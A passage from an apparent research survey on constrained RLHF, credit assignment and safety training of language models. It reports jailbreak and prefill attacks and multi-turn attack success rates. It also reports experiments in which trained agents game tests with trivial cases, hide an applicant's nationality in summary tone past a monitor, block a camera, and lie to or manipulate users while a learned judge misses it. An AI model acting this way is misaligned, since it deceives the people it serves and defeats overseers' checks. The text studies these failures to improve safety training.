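The algorithm learns about these hidden quantities by asking people three kinds of question, each with a one-bit answer:

- Which of these two runs is more helpful?
- Which of these two runs is more harmless?
- Is this single run harmless enough?

A *link function*, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, turns a difference in total scores into the probability of each answer. For the third question, the difference is between the run's total harmlessness and $b$. Here $b$ plays the same role as the virtual borderline answer in Safe RLHF.

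If the link function is known, the algorithm can run it backwards. It asks $M$ people the same question, takes the share $\hat p$ who prefer the first run, and computes

$$\hat x = \ln \frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}$$

If 47 of 64 people prefer the first run, the estimated difference is about 1.0. The estimate is rough, since one standard error either way gives a range from 0.75 to 1.3. A unanimous answer would give an infinite difference, so the algorithm clips $\hat p$ to the range possible for runs of that length.

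The first of their two algorithms uses these differences to assign credit. For every state and action, people compare a run that starts with that action with a run that follows the policy from the same state. The average difference is the action's advantage, which includes its effects through the end of the run. Human judgement of whole runs replaces the critic, so there is no parameter $w$ to choose. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of each action according to its helpfulness advantage plus λ times its harmlessness advantage. It updates λ from the answers to the third question.

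This requires many human answers and the ability to restart the environment from any state. In the paper's test problem, which has 10 states and 4 actions, a single update with 64 people per question requires 5,184 answers, even if the program samples only one run for each comparison.

The second algorithm nudges all the policy's parameters by a small amount μ in a random direction $v$. People then compare runs from the nudged policy with runs from the current one, rather than comparing every action. If the nudged runs are better by $\hat x$, the estimated gradient is $(d/\mu)\,\hat x\, v$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The comparison shows whether the change improved the policy as a whole, without crediting any particular step.

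For the first algorithm, Liu and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit are both at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the number of updates and $H$ is the length of the runs that people judge. The first term is the ordinary training error. The last comes from cutting off an endless interaction, and it is about 0.002 in their test, with γ = 0.9 and $H = 80$. At γ = 0.99, people would have to judge runs as long as the credit window worked out earlier, over 900 steps, to bring it below 0.01.

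The middle term, the error from asking a limited number of people, is more worrying than it looks because of the constant $L$, which measures how strongly an error in $\hat p$ affects the estimated difference. When one run is far better than another, nearly everybody prefers it, so the answers are almost the same whether the difference is 8 or 10. With the Bradley-Terry model, $L$ grows exponentially with the largest possible total, reaching about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and about $10^{43}$ at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, and the simulations went much better than the bound suggests. For the first algorithm, increasing $M$ from 64 to 256 made almost no difference.

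The second algorithm's training error falls only as $d/T^{1/4}$. Halving it takes 16 times as many updates, compared with 4 times for the first algorithm. Its other two terms are also larger and grow with $d$.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- *Finite states and actions.* The proofs use a separate parameter for each action in each state. Texts of limited length are finite in number, but no computer could store a table of them.
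- *A known link function.* If people are simply twice as decisive as the model assumes, all estimated differences double and a policy on the right side of the limit still appears to be there. If the shape of the function is wrong, the average can end up on the wrong side. People must also weigh late events according to γ, which nobody has shown that they do.
- *A strictly feasible policy.* Some policy has to beat the limit by a known margin ξ. The algorithms use this margin to cap λ at $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$.

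Even if all this holds, the safety guarantee covers the average harmlessness of all $T$ policies, so safe policies can offset unsafe ones. The cycle at the start of this section would satisfy this guarantee. A developer could turn the average into a usable policy by storing all $T$ versions and picking one at random for each conversation, but some users would then get a version that breaks the limit.

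### Keeping every policy within the limit

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that every policy used during training must meet the limit, including the nudged policies whose answers people see. The limit still applies to expected harmlessness rather than to each conversation.

They use the same three kinds of question but replace λ with a *log barrier*. If the margin is the policy's harmlessness minus the minimum, the objective for one constraint is

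$$V_r + \eta \ln(\text{margin})$$

where $V_r$ is expected helpfulness and η is a small constant. As the margin shrinks to zero, the logarithm falls without limit. In the gradient, the weight on safety is η divided by the margin. With η = 0.05, it is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 5 at a margin of 0.01. This weight does the job of λ, but it depends on the present margin instead of past violations, so it doesn't lag.

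In the two-step problem with a barrier of η = 0.05, the policy chooses B 35% of the time. This gives a margin of 0.025 and a weight of 2, which equals the best λ. The reward is 2.35 instead of 2.4 because the policy stays clear of the limit.

An accurate barrier needs an accurate margin, and the algorithm has only people's noisy answers. It deals with this in three ways.

To be cautious, the algorithm subtracts a confidence width from each estimated margin. If the estimate is 0.30 and the width is 0.10, the algorithm treats the margin as 0.20. An underestimate only pushes the policy away from the limit more strongly.

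In paired runs, the current policy and the nudged one share a random seed, so they behave identically until they first choose different actions, and most of the random variation cancels out. Sharing a seed is easy for a language model's own sampling, but in a conversation the seed would also have to fix the user's behaviour, which is possible only with a simulated user. Each pair also gets its own random direction for the nudge, because an estimate from a single direction can be far off even with a lot of feedback.

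With *adaptive steps*, no update may use up more than half of the cautious margin. In the example, one step can use up at most 0.10, however large the extra reward looks.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy during training breaks the limit and the final policy is close to the best one. This guarantee requires training to start from a policy known to be safe. It also requires that, near the limit, there is always a change that improves every constraint the policy is close to breaking. The guaranteed minimum margin shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints, and with three constraints it is at most about 0.00001 times η. A longer horizon also makes safe steps smaller, because it raises the bound on how much a parameter change can affect the total cost. That bound is about 32 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

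In their first experiment, they compared the log barrier with the second algorithm from Liu and colleagues on a small simulated problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. They used either many simulated evaluators (low noise) or few (high noise).

| Noise | Method | Updates that broke a limit | Worst margin of any policy run | Reward below the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
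| Low | Log barrier | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| Low | Primal-dual (λ) | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| High | Log barrier | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| High | Primal-dual (λ) | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The starting policy was 1.44 below the best possible reward, so the log barrier achieved only about 60% of the possible improvement with low noise and 35% with high noise. Most of the remaining gap comes from uncertainty, since doubling the number of compared pairs reduced it from 0.58 to 0.48 with no loss of safety.

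In one of the additional tests, giving the λ method the more accurate paired runs reduced its violations only from 66.6% to 64.1% of updates. So noisy gradients were not the main reason it broke the limit in this problem. The main reason was probably that λ reacted slowly.

The second experiment trained only an eight-parameter adapter on a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF simulated 256 evaluators for each question. The log barrier raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the smallest margin that Chen and colleagues measured was +0.025. The λ method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its updates had a negative measured margin, and the worst was −0.51. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.05, so the smallest positive margin can't be distinguished from zero. The algorithm's safety settings also came from measurements on the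 model instead of the constants in the proof, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover this run.

In this experiment, each prompt was a state and the complete answer was the action. The theory covers sequences, but the only test on a language model was a bandit problem.

### How many answers would a guarantee take?

To get within ε of the best reward, Chen and colleagues need on the order of

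$$\varepsilon^{-6} + d^3 \varepsilon^{-5} \ \text{runs and} \ \varepsilon^{-8} + d^5 \varepsilon^{-7} \ \text{answers}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. They point out that the leading terms don't depend on $d$, the number of trained parameters. This is true for very small ε, but in the formula for answers the first term only becomes the larger one when ε is below $1/d^5$. For the eight-parameter adapter, that means an error below 0.00003. At a more realistic ε of 0.1, the second term is about 3,000 times the first, and the total is about 330 billion answers. For a model with billions of trained parameters, the formula gives a number that no amount of money could buy.

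The experiments used fewer answers than the theory requires, but still far more than people could supply. With the paper's settings, the number of answers in one run comes to:

| Experiment | Updates | Answers per update | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated problem, high noise | 2,000 | 20,480 | 41 million |
| Simulated problem, low noise | 2,000 | 655,360 | 1.3 billion |
| Language model, eight parameters | 300 | 524,288 | 157 million |

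The language-model run needed nearly 6,000 times as many judgements as there are training pairs in the public Safe RLHF dataset that Li, Ju and Shroff used. At ten seconds each, the judgements would take one person working full-time more than 200 years. An existing dataset can't replace them, because each update needs judgements about the newest policy, and these have to be made during training.

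A developer could get enough answers by using a model as the judge, as the experiment did. But the guarantee would then cover only harm according to that judge, and a single model's errors don't average out over 256 simulated opinions. The same limitation applies to human annotators, though less severely. Both guarantees define harmlessness as whatever drives the annotators' answers, so they don't cover harm that annotators can't yet see when they judge.

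Testing is an easier way to deal with an oscillating method. A policy that cycles around the limit is within it for part of each cycle, so a developer can save versions during training and release one that passes a test on fresh prompts, much as HC-RLHF tests its final model. In the language-model experiment, the λ method's safe versions had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still higher than the log barrier's 2.74. Unsafe policies can still run during training, which may be acceptable if they respond only to simulated users, but not if they control a robot or respond to real people.

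## Does finer credit make safety training of language models hold up better?

The guarantees in the last section hold only with far more human judgements than anyone could collect for a full-size language model, so only experiments can show whether finer credit makes such a model safer. Most experiments so far divide credit among the tokens of a single answer, a level at which safety training has a known weakness.

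### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training *shallow* if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Much of its safety seems to depend on those words. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its answers were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

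The two models' next-token probabilities on harmful answers differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. When an answer already began with five tokens of a harmful reply, the chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 such tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

A single score for the whole answer permits this because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

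$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Training can make the product small by shrinking only the first factor. In the earlier example, a model opened with "Sure" half the time and then gave harmful instructions 80% of the time, so 40% of its answers were harmful. Suppose training cuts the chance of "Sure" to 0.1% and changes nothing else. Only 0.08% of answers are then harmful, which is well below a limit of 1%, so λ falls. But the model still gives harmful instructions 80% of the time after opening with "Sure".

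Exact credit for every token would not solve this, because even a perfect critic can assign credit only to text that the model has produced. Qi and colleagues point out that RLHF scores answers the model itself writes, and a model that almost always refuses hardly ever writes the openings that would lead to a penalty. If "Sure" has a 0.1% chance of opening an answer, a batch of 1,000 answers contains about one that provides any information about what follows it.

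*S2T-RLHF* (2026) criticises the single score for another reason. If the critic is poor, most tokens in an answer get an advantage of the same sign, so one update hardly distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. As an earlier section showed, this is mostly noise that averages out over many answers, though averaging can't help with answer openings that almost never occur.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation that doesn't depend on the training objective. Language models tend to continue an answer the way it began, so later tokens are often nearly certain, and training has little effect on near-certain probabilities. A token's probability $p$ changes with its own score in the network at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. The paper proves that, under this tendency, late positions contribute little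 to the gradient when training starts from a base model. A method that shifts credit towards later tokens also has to overcome their small contribution to the gradient.

### Deeper safety from new examples

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, the training text began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. People and safety-trained models would hardly ever write such a text. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

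| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised attack prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Safety improved most on the tests that closely resembled the new training examples, and the optimised attacks still succeeded about half as often as before. Finer credit did not cause these gains, because the supervised training gave every token of a refusal the same weight.

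In a second experiment, treating tokens differently did help. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers added a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest, the rate rose only to 4.6%. The penalty lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most a few points. It protects existing safety training, but it doesn't identify which tokens cause harm.

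These were models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence against multi-turn attacks, still describes safety training as shallow. It trains the model to write an assessment and a decision before answering, rather than trying to make safety training deeper. The trained and untrained models differ throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and hardly at all afterwards. Safety therefore still depends on an early decision, but no longer on a few words of refusal.

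### Measuring risk at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, write the safety limit at the level of tokens. Their method, RSA, defines the expected harm after a token as

$$Q_c(s_t, a_t) = c_t + \Phi\big(V_c(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR, which averages only the worst outcomes, whereas in an ordinary MDP it would average over everything that may come next. The measure is called *nested* because the formula applies Φ again at every token, and it is stricter than a CVaR limit on whole answers.

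Suppose one answer in ten takes a risky turn, and one in ten of those causes harm with a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.01, and the average over the worst tenth of whole answers is 0.1. A nested measure instead averages over the worst tenth at each of the two steps. After the risky turn, the worst tenth of outcomes has a cost of 1. The worst tenth of first steps is the risky turn, so the nested cost is also 1.

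In practice, RSA trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, as SACPO does, using comparisons between whole answers. Its information about harm is one judgement per pair of answers, and it doesn't estimate a harm score for each token. In the safety stage, it controls drift by adding a term to the DPO loss that measures how far the model's probabilities at each token have moved from those of the helpful model. If Φ were an average, this term would be the KL divergence at each token. With CVaR, extreme changes count for more.

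DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, judged answers to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and answers to 83 attack prompts for safety. RSA and SACPO both did better than Safe RLHF, and RSA achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than SACPO. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

We can learn little about credit from the comparison with Safe RLHF, because Zhang and colleagues used its publicly released models, which were trained differently. SACPO is the better baseline because it shared RSA's data, code and nearly all its settings. But RSA differs from SACPO in both the token-level term and the risk measure. The main comparisons don't include a version of RSA with an ordinary average in place of Φ, which would separate the two effects.

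### From single answers to whole conversations

*TRACE* presents a method of the same name (unrelated to TraCeS) that trains on single answers but is meant to keep long conversations safe. The paper first proves that the training loss on single prompts can't by itself bound the risk in a conversation. Two models can behave identically on every training prompt, and so have equal losses, yet in a five-turn conversation unlike those prompts, one gives no unsafe answers and the other gives five. Even a small risk at each turn also compounds, as an earlier section showed.

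The proposition also applies to tokens, where the shallow shortcut is to make one token of a harmful answer unlikely. This can lower a preference loss while leaving the rest of the answer just as likely once it has begun. The argument applies to any loss on a limited set of contexts, including *TRACE*'s own loss and the loss from training on a fixed set of conversations.

A bound is possible with further assumptions. If $R$ is the expected number of unsafe answers in a conversation, then

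$$R \le \big[1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\big]\,B + L$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $B$ is the *risk budget*, the probability that the original model would give to unsafe next tokens, added up over all the contexts that the trained model meets.
- $\rho$ is *coverage*, the share of this budget in contexts that match a training example with the same harmful intent.
- $\Delta$ is *suppression*, which measures how much less likely training made unsafe tokens in the matching examples. A tenfold reduction is a $\Delta$ of 2.3.
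- $\varepsilon$ is *transfer slack*, which allows the risk in a conversation to differ from the risk in its matching example by a factor of up to $e^\varepsilon$.
- $L$ is *leakage*, any increase in unsafe probability in contexts that training didn't cover.

With a budget of 1, 80% coverage, tenfold suppression, a slack factor of 1.35 ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) and leakage of 0.05, the bound is about 0.40. It rises to 0.84 if conversations resemble the training examples less closely and the slack factor is 2.7 ($\varepsilon = 1$). Without leakage, the bound is below the original budget only if some contexts are covered and $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$.

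The bound is useful mainly as a list of ways single-turn training can fail to carry over. It can't certify that a model has become safer, because $B$ describes the original model in the trained model's conversations, not in the original model's own. The experiments measure attack success, not the quantities in the bound. The rule for dividing credit among the tokens of a refusal doesn't appear in the bound, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

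### Crediting the word before the refusal

Each training example in *TRACE* contains a harmful request, a safe answer and a rejected answer. For every token of the safe answer, the method compares two frozen models, the original and a copy that no longer refuses. The contrast $r_j$ is the log ratio of the probabilities the two models give to the token. A large contrast is evidence that the token belongs to a refusal.

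In "I cannot help", the contrast may be strong at "cannot" and weak at "I", although "I" is where the refusal began. *TRACE* therefore gives each token a discounted return, which includes the evidence that comes after it:

$$G_j = r_j + \gamma\, G_{j+1}$$

If an answer has two tokens with contrasts $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is larger, their returns are $a + \gamma b$ and $b$, so the first token ranks higher when $a > (1-\gamma)\,b$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 1$, the returns are 1.1 and 1. A method that uses only each token's own contrast could never rank the first token higher.

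The method then compares each return with the median for that answer and turns the result into a bounded weight. Tokens with higher weights count for more when the model learns to imitate the safe answer. In a token-level MDP, $G_j$ is the return from that token to the end of the answer, so this is multi-step credit assignment within an answer, but the method doesn't pass credit back to earlier turns. It is also not constrained reinforcement learning, because it has no cost limit or multiplier, and the safe answers come from a dataset instead of the model's own attempts.

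*TRACE* makes two further changes to the loss. In the rejected answers, it selects at most 10 positions where the tokens have gained the most probability relative to the original model, and lowers the probability of those tokens and some likely alternatives. It also penalises large gradients to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

### Where the gain came from

The researchers trained five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 400 single-turn examples and tested them with seven multi-turn attacks. An attack succeeded if any turn produced a harmful answer. Attacks succeeded least often with *TRACE* in all 35 combinations of model and attack, with a mean success rate of 28.98%. The paper's summary gives 52.81% for previous methods, while its results section gives 51.88% for the best earlier method on each model. One attack still succeeded 76.73% of the time on one model.

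Ordinary single-turn safety training sometimes worsened results. On Qwen-3.6-27B, every earlier method raised the mean from the original model's 47.14% to between 54.68% and 59.40%, while *TRACE* lowered it to 34.43%.

Some of the reported baselines need checking. Untrained Qwen-3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same success rates to two decimal places on all seven attacks, which is very unlikely for two different models. Any error would affect the baselines more than the ranking of the trained models.

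Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.23 points. Excessive caution was a bigger problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous rose from 5.48% to 17.23%. A milder setting reduced them to 12.15%, and its mean attack success was 31.32%. With W-DOOR, an earlier method that weights each token by its own contrast, the model refused 11.75% of the harmless prompts, but attack success was 59.28%. So extra caution doesn't explain most of *TRACE*'s advantage over W-DOOR.

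These comparisons mix several changes. The versions of *TRACE* trained on Llama-3.1-8B show more clearly what each part contributed.

| Version | Mean success of seven attacks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 59.87% |
| No training on safe answers | 50.37% |
| Safe answers, but no refusal evidence in the weights | 42.08% |
| Weights from each token's own contrast (γ = 0) | 43.55% |
| Full method (γ = 0.5) | 27.14% |
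| Longer look-ahead (γ = 0.9) | 40.26% |
| Full method without the loss on selected harmful tokens | 34.91% |

The rows for γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 provide the cleanest test of credit assignment, because they use the same examples, loss and frozen models. Letting earlier tokens share in later evidence lowered attack success by 16 points. Each token's own contrast was of no use by itself, since it did slightly worse than weights without any refusal evidence. (The paper notes that removing the evidence also disturbs the way the method scales its weights, so that row is only a rough baseline.)

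However, the gain almost disappears at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the credit window is about two tokens long, and evidence five tokens later counts for only 3%. The result therefore supports a very short look-ahead but provides little support for long-range credit. The researchers tried three values of γ on one model, the same one they used to explore the method's settings, so the best value may look better there than it would elsewhere. The method did, however, reach similar success rates on the other four models.

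A simpler explanation may be that a short look-ahead mostly adds weight to the opening words, if refusal evidence is concentrated near the start of a response, as it was in Qi and colleagues' models. Testing a version that gives those words the same extra weight without using the frozen models would show whether the evidence itself matters.

Changing the number of selected positions in the rejected answers also gave uneven results. Attack success was 38.65% when the method lowered the probability of the whole rejected answer, 27.14% when it selected 10 positions, and 46.60% when it selected 20. Targeting positions more precisely may help here, but the number of positions also affects which alternative tokens the method suppresses and how it scales the loss.

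### Weighting the turns of a conversation

In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text, first on about 500 examples that included refusals and then on 7,000 conversations from a new dataset. In the second stage, the model made eight attempts at each conversation, and a larger model scored the helpfulness and safety of each turn rather than each token.

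Some turns are clearly safe, while at others the model refuses in some attempts and complies in the rest. Zhu and colleagues give these inconsistent turns more weight:

$$U_t = \text{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\text{mean}_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Here the variance and mean are over the safety scores at turn $t$ across the eight attempts, and $\alpha_t$ is the turn's weight. An attempt's reward is the weighted sum of its turn scores, with helpfulness counting one-tenth as much as safety.

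The formula for $U_t$ has two limitations. If safety scores ran from 0 to 1, $U_t$ could never exceed about 0.16, so one turn in a four-turn conversation could get a weight of at most 28%, barely more than the 25% it gets under equal weights. A wider scale would allow larger differences. Also, if all eight attempts are equally unsafe at some turn, the variance is zero and so is $U_t$, whatever the mean. The paper claims that the exponential term handles this case, but that term is multiplied by zero.

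The weights also don't show which answer caused the harm. With or without them, GRPO, the training algorithm, penalizes the second answer for a harmful fifth answer as much as it penalizes the fifth. Zhu and colleagues start from a limit on average safety but replace it with a fixed trade-off during training, so this isn't constrained training either.

They tested the weighting on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in eight-turn conversations. The win rates below compare each version with the original model.

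| Version | Attack success | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Equal weights | 29.5% | 27.4% | 53.5% |
| Variance weights | 28.1% | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Score of the least safe turn | 10.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% |

Attack success fell by almost 21 points in total, and by more than 19 without the special weights. That 19-point drop probably came from the refusal examples, the new conversations and the safety scores. An earlier method trained on 30,000 human-labelled single-turn examples reached 30.9%, so even the conversation data may not have been essential for this result.

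The weights had a much larger effect on helpfulness, but that result looks unstable. When Zhu and colleagues kept the variance weights and made helpfulness count as much as safety, the helpfulness win rate fell from 63.2% to 26.7%. Rewarding helpfulness more is unlikely to make a model so much less helpful. They ran each benchmark only once, so it would take repeated training runs to distinguish the effect of the weights from chance.

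Scoring a conversation by its least safe turn reduced attack success far more than the variance weights did. This scoring changes the definition of a safe conversation, because several good turns can no longer offset a bad one. It is closer to the stricter safety limits described in an earlier section than to better credit assignment.

### Tool-using agents

Zhang and colleagues also tested RSA on R-Judge, a set of 569 records of agents working in areas such as finance and programming. The model reads each record and decides whether the agent behaved safely. Where the agent was attacked, Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised 64.0% of the unsafe records and 39.7% of the safe ones. After training with SACPO, the figures were 83.0% and 22.9%, so the model mostly just called more records unsafe. With RSA's CVaR version, they were 81.0% and 49.1%, so the model got better at telling the two apart.

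But recognising harm in a finished record is a different skill from avoiding it while acting. None of RSA, *TRACE* and Zhu and colleagues' method trained an agent whose tool calls carried a safety cost, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of credit assignment on agents.

*TRACE*'s positive result also may not hold for agents. An agent's harmful payment may result from a search dozens of actions earlier, but with a discount of 0.5 per token, evidence 20 tokens later gets less than a millionth of its full weight. An agent would need a discount per action or a critic that can predict the harm, and the experiments on single answers tested neither.

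## Can multi-step credit assignment make a system less safe?

Multi-step credit assignment attributes later harm to the actions that led to it, but it does the same with later reward. Suppose the user in the five-answer conversation from the first section gives higher ratings once the role-play starts. With multi-step credit, the second answer, which agreed to the role-play, gets part of the credit for those ratings. Training discourages that answer only if somebody also records the harm that follows.

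The argument that multi-step credit can make a system less safe has four premises:

1. A policy credited with later reward gains from early actions that make the reward easier to get.
2. Some of these actions work by steering the user, the task or the evaluation.
3. Overseers may not recognise the plan, because each step looks acceptable.
4. A cost model trained on the overseers' labels then gives the plan no cost, so a safety limit doesn't discourage it.

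The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of multi-step credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version in *MONA*. In their terms, an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it could raise the agent's training score. This incentive covers every later state and reward under multi-step credit, but only the present step's state and reward under single-step credit.

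Agents don't always learn to exploit such an incentive. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues report as inconclusive, two language-model agents competed in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. When training assigned credit across auctions, the agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hints such as "I'm not going to push very hard this round". They still ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did when training assigned credit for one auction at a time.

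### Foresight from an overseer

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues call it *multi-step* if at least two steps are necessary for the high return and neither is sufficient by itself. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on the reward of its own step:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t, a_t) = r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

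Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. Ordinary single-turn RLHF works much the same way.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each action with later rewards as well, on three tasks.

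Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The second was mainly the share of tests that the program passed. If a varied set and a trivial set of tests each earn 0.1, and the program passes 70% of the varied set and 100% of the trivial set, the total rewards are 0.8 and 1.1. Multi-step credit therefore favours trivial tests. Single-step credit counts only the 0.1 that each set earns, so it favours neither.

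After about 500 training steps, the model trained with the ordinary method was exploiting this difference. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on those tests. Each method had ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already coded too well for training to improve it.

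*Loan applications.* The same kind of model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. In the constructed data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Without nationality, the best possible average reward was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

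MONA reached a reward of about 0.4, while ordinary training reached a higher one because the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, which the summary presented as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary instead emphasized very little disposable income. Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary model's reward but had no effect on the MONA model's.

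In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. By the end of training, it did this 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA did it 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than prevent an agent from discovering the strategy.

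These results support the second premise, since the agents learned to manipulate the tests, the later decision and the camera. They provide less evidence about the approval part of MONA. The two language-model tasks had no separate approval score and used the existing reward for the first step as approval. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy already known to do the task correctly, which no real overseer would have.

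In these tasks, the agents trained with MONA missed out only on reward that the designer didn't want them to earn. The experiments therefore don't measure how much reward an agent loses by avoiding a plan that is surprising but good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn that move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved it.

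### Would a safety limit have noticed?

The loan task also tests the last two premises. A monitor, another language model, read every summary and penalised mentions of nationality on a scale from 0 to 1. The average penalty fell below 0.002 for both methods. If that penalty had been the cost in a safety limit, both models would have met the limit and λ would have fallen to zero, even though one model's decisions depended on nationality.

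A mistake in one run suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide nationality. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid it in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor missed the harm but did not cause the evasion.

The evidence that people would miss such plans is weaker. Anyone who read ten identical tests would notice the problem and could reward variety in the first step. The slanted summaries are harder to spot, because each one is plausible alone and the bias is visible only when comparing summaries of otherwise identical applications. But the monitor was a language model with narrow instructions, and the experiment didn't test human reviewers.

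### Manipulation within one or two turns

Short-sighted training can also teach harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. They scored each conversation by summing the ratings for its turns.

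| Setting | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | To encourage harmful urges |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with extreme views |
| Help with a booking | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks |

The first two settings had only one turn, so credit could not cross turns. In the booking setting it could, but a lie also earned a good rating immediately, because the user couldn't see the error message. Only the advice setting clearly depended on a later turn. The simulated user took the risky action, enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

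They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better algorithms to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the experiment provides no evidence for this. The study shows that ratings can directly reward manipulation, but the extra danger from assigning credit over more steps remains a prediction.

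The study does support the claim that a learned judge can miss harm. GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and removed conversations it considered harmful from the booking data. The trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag. Adding safety data, including examples from the Safe RLHF project, had little effect even when it made up to 75% of the training data.

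The harm was also hard to find with standard tests. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the others. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and flattery were no worse than before training. A limit on average cost has a similar weakness, because harm to 2% of users adds at most 0.02 to the average if each harmful answer has a cost of 1.

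### When short-sighted training isn't short-sighted

Setting γ = 0 doesn't guarantee that a policy ignores the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives its reward.

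| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

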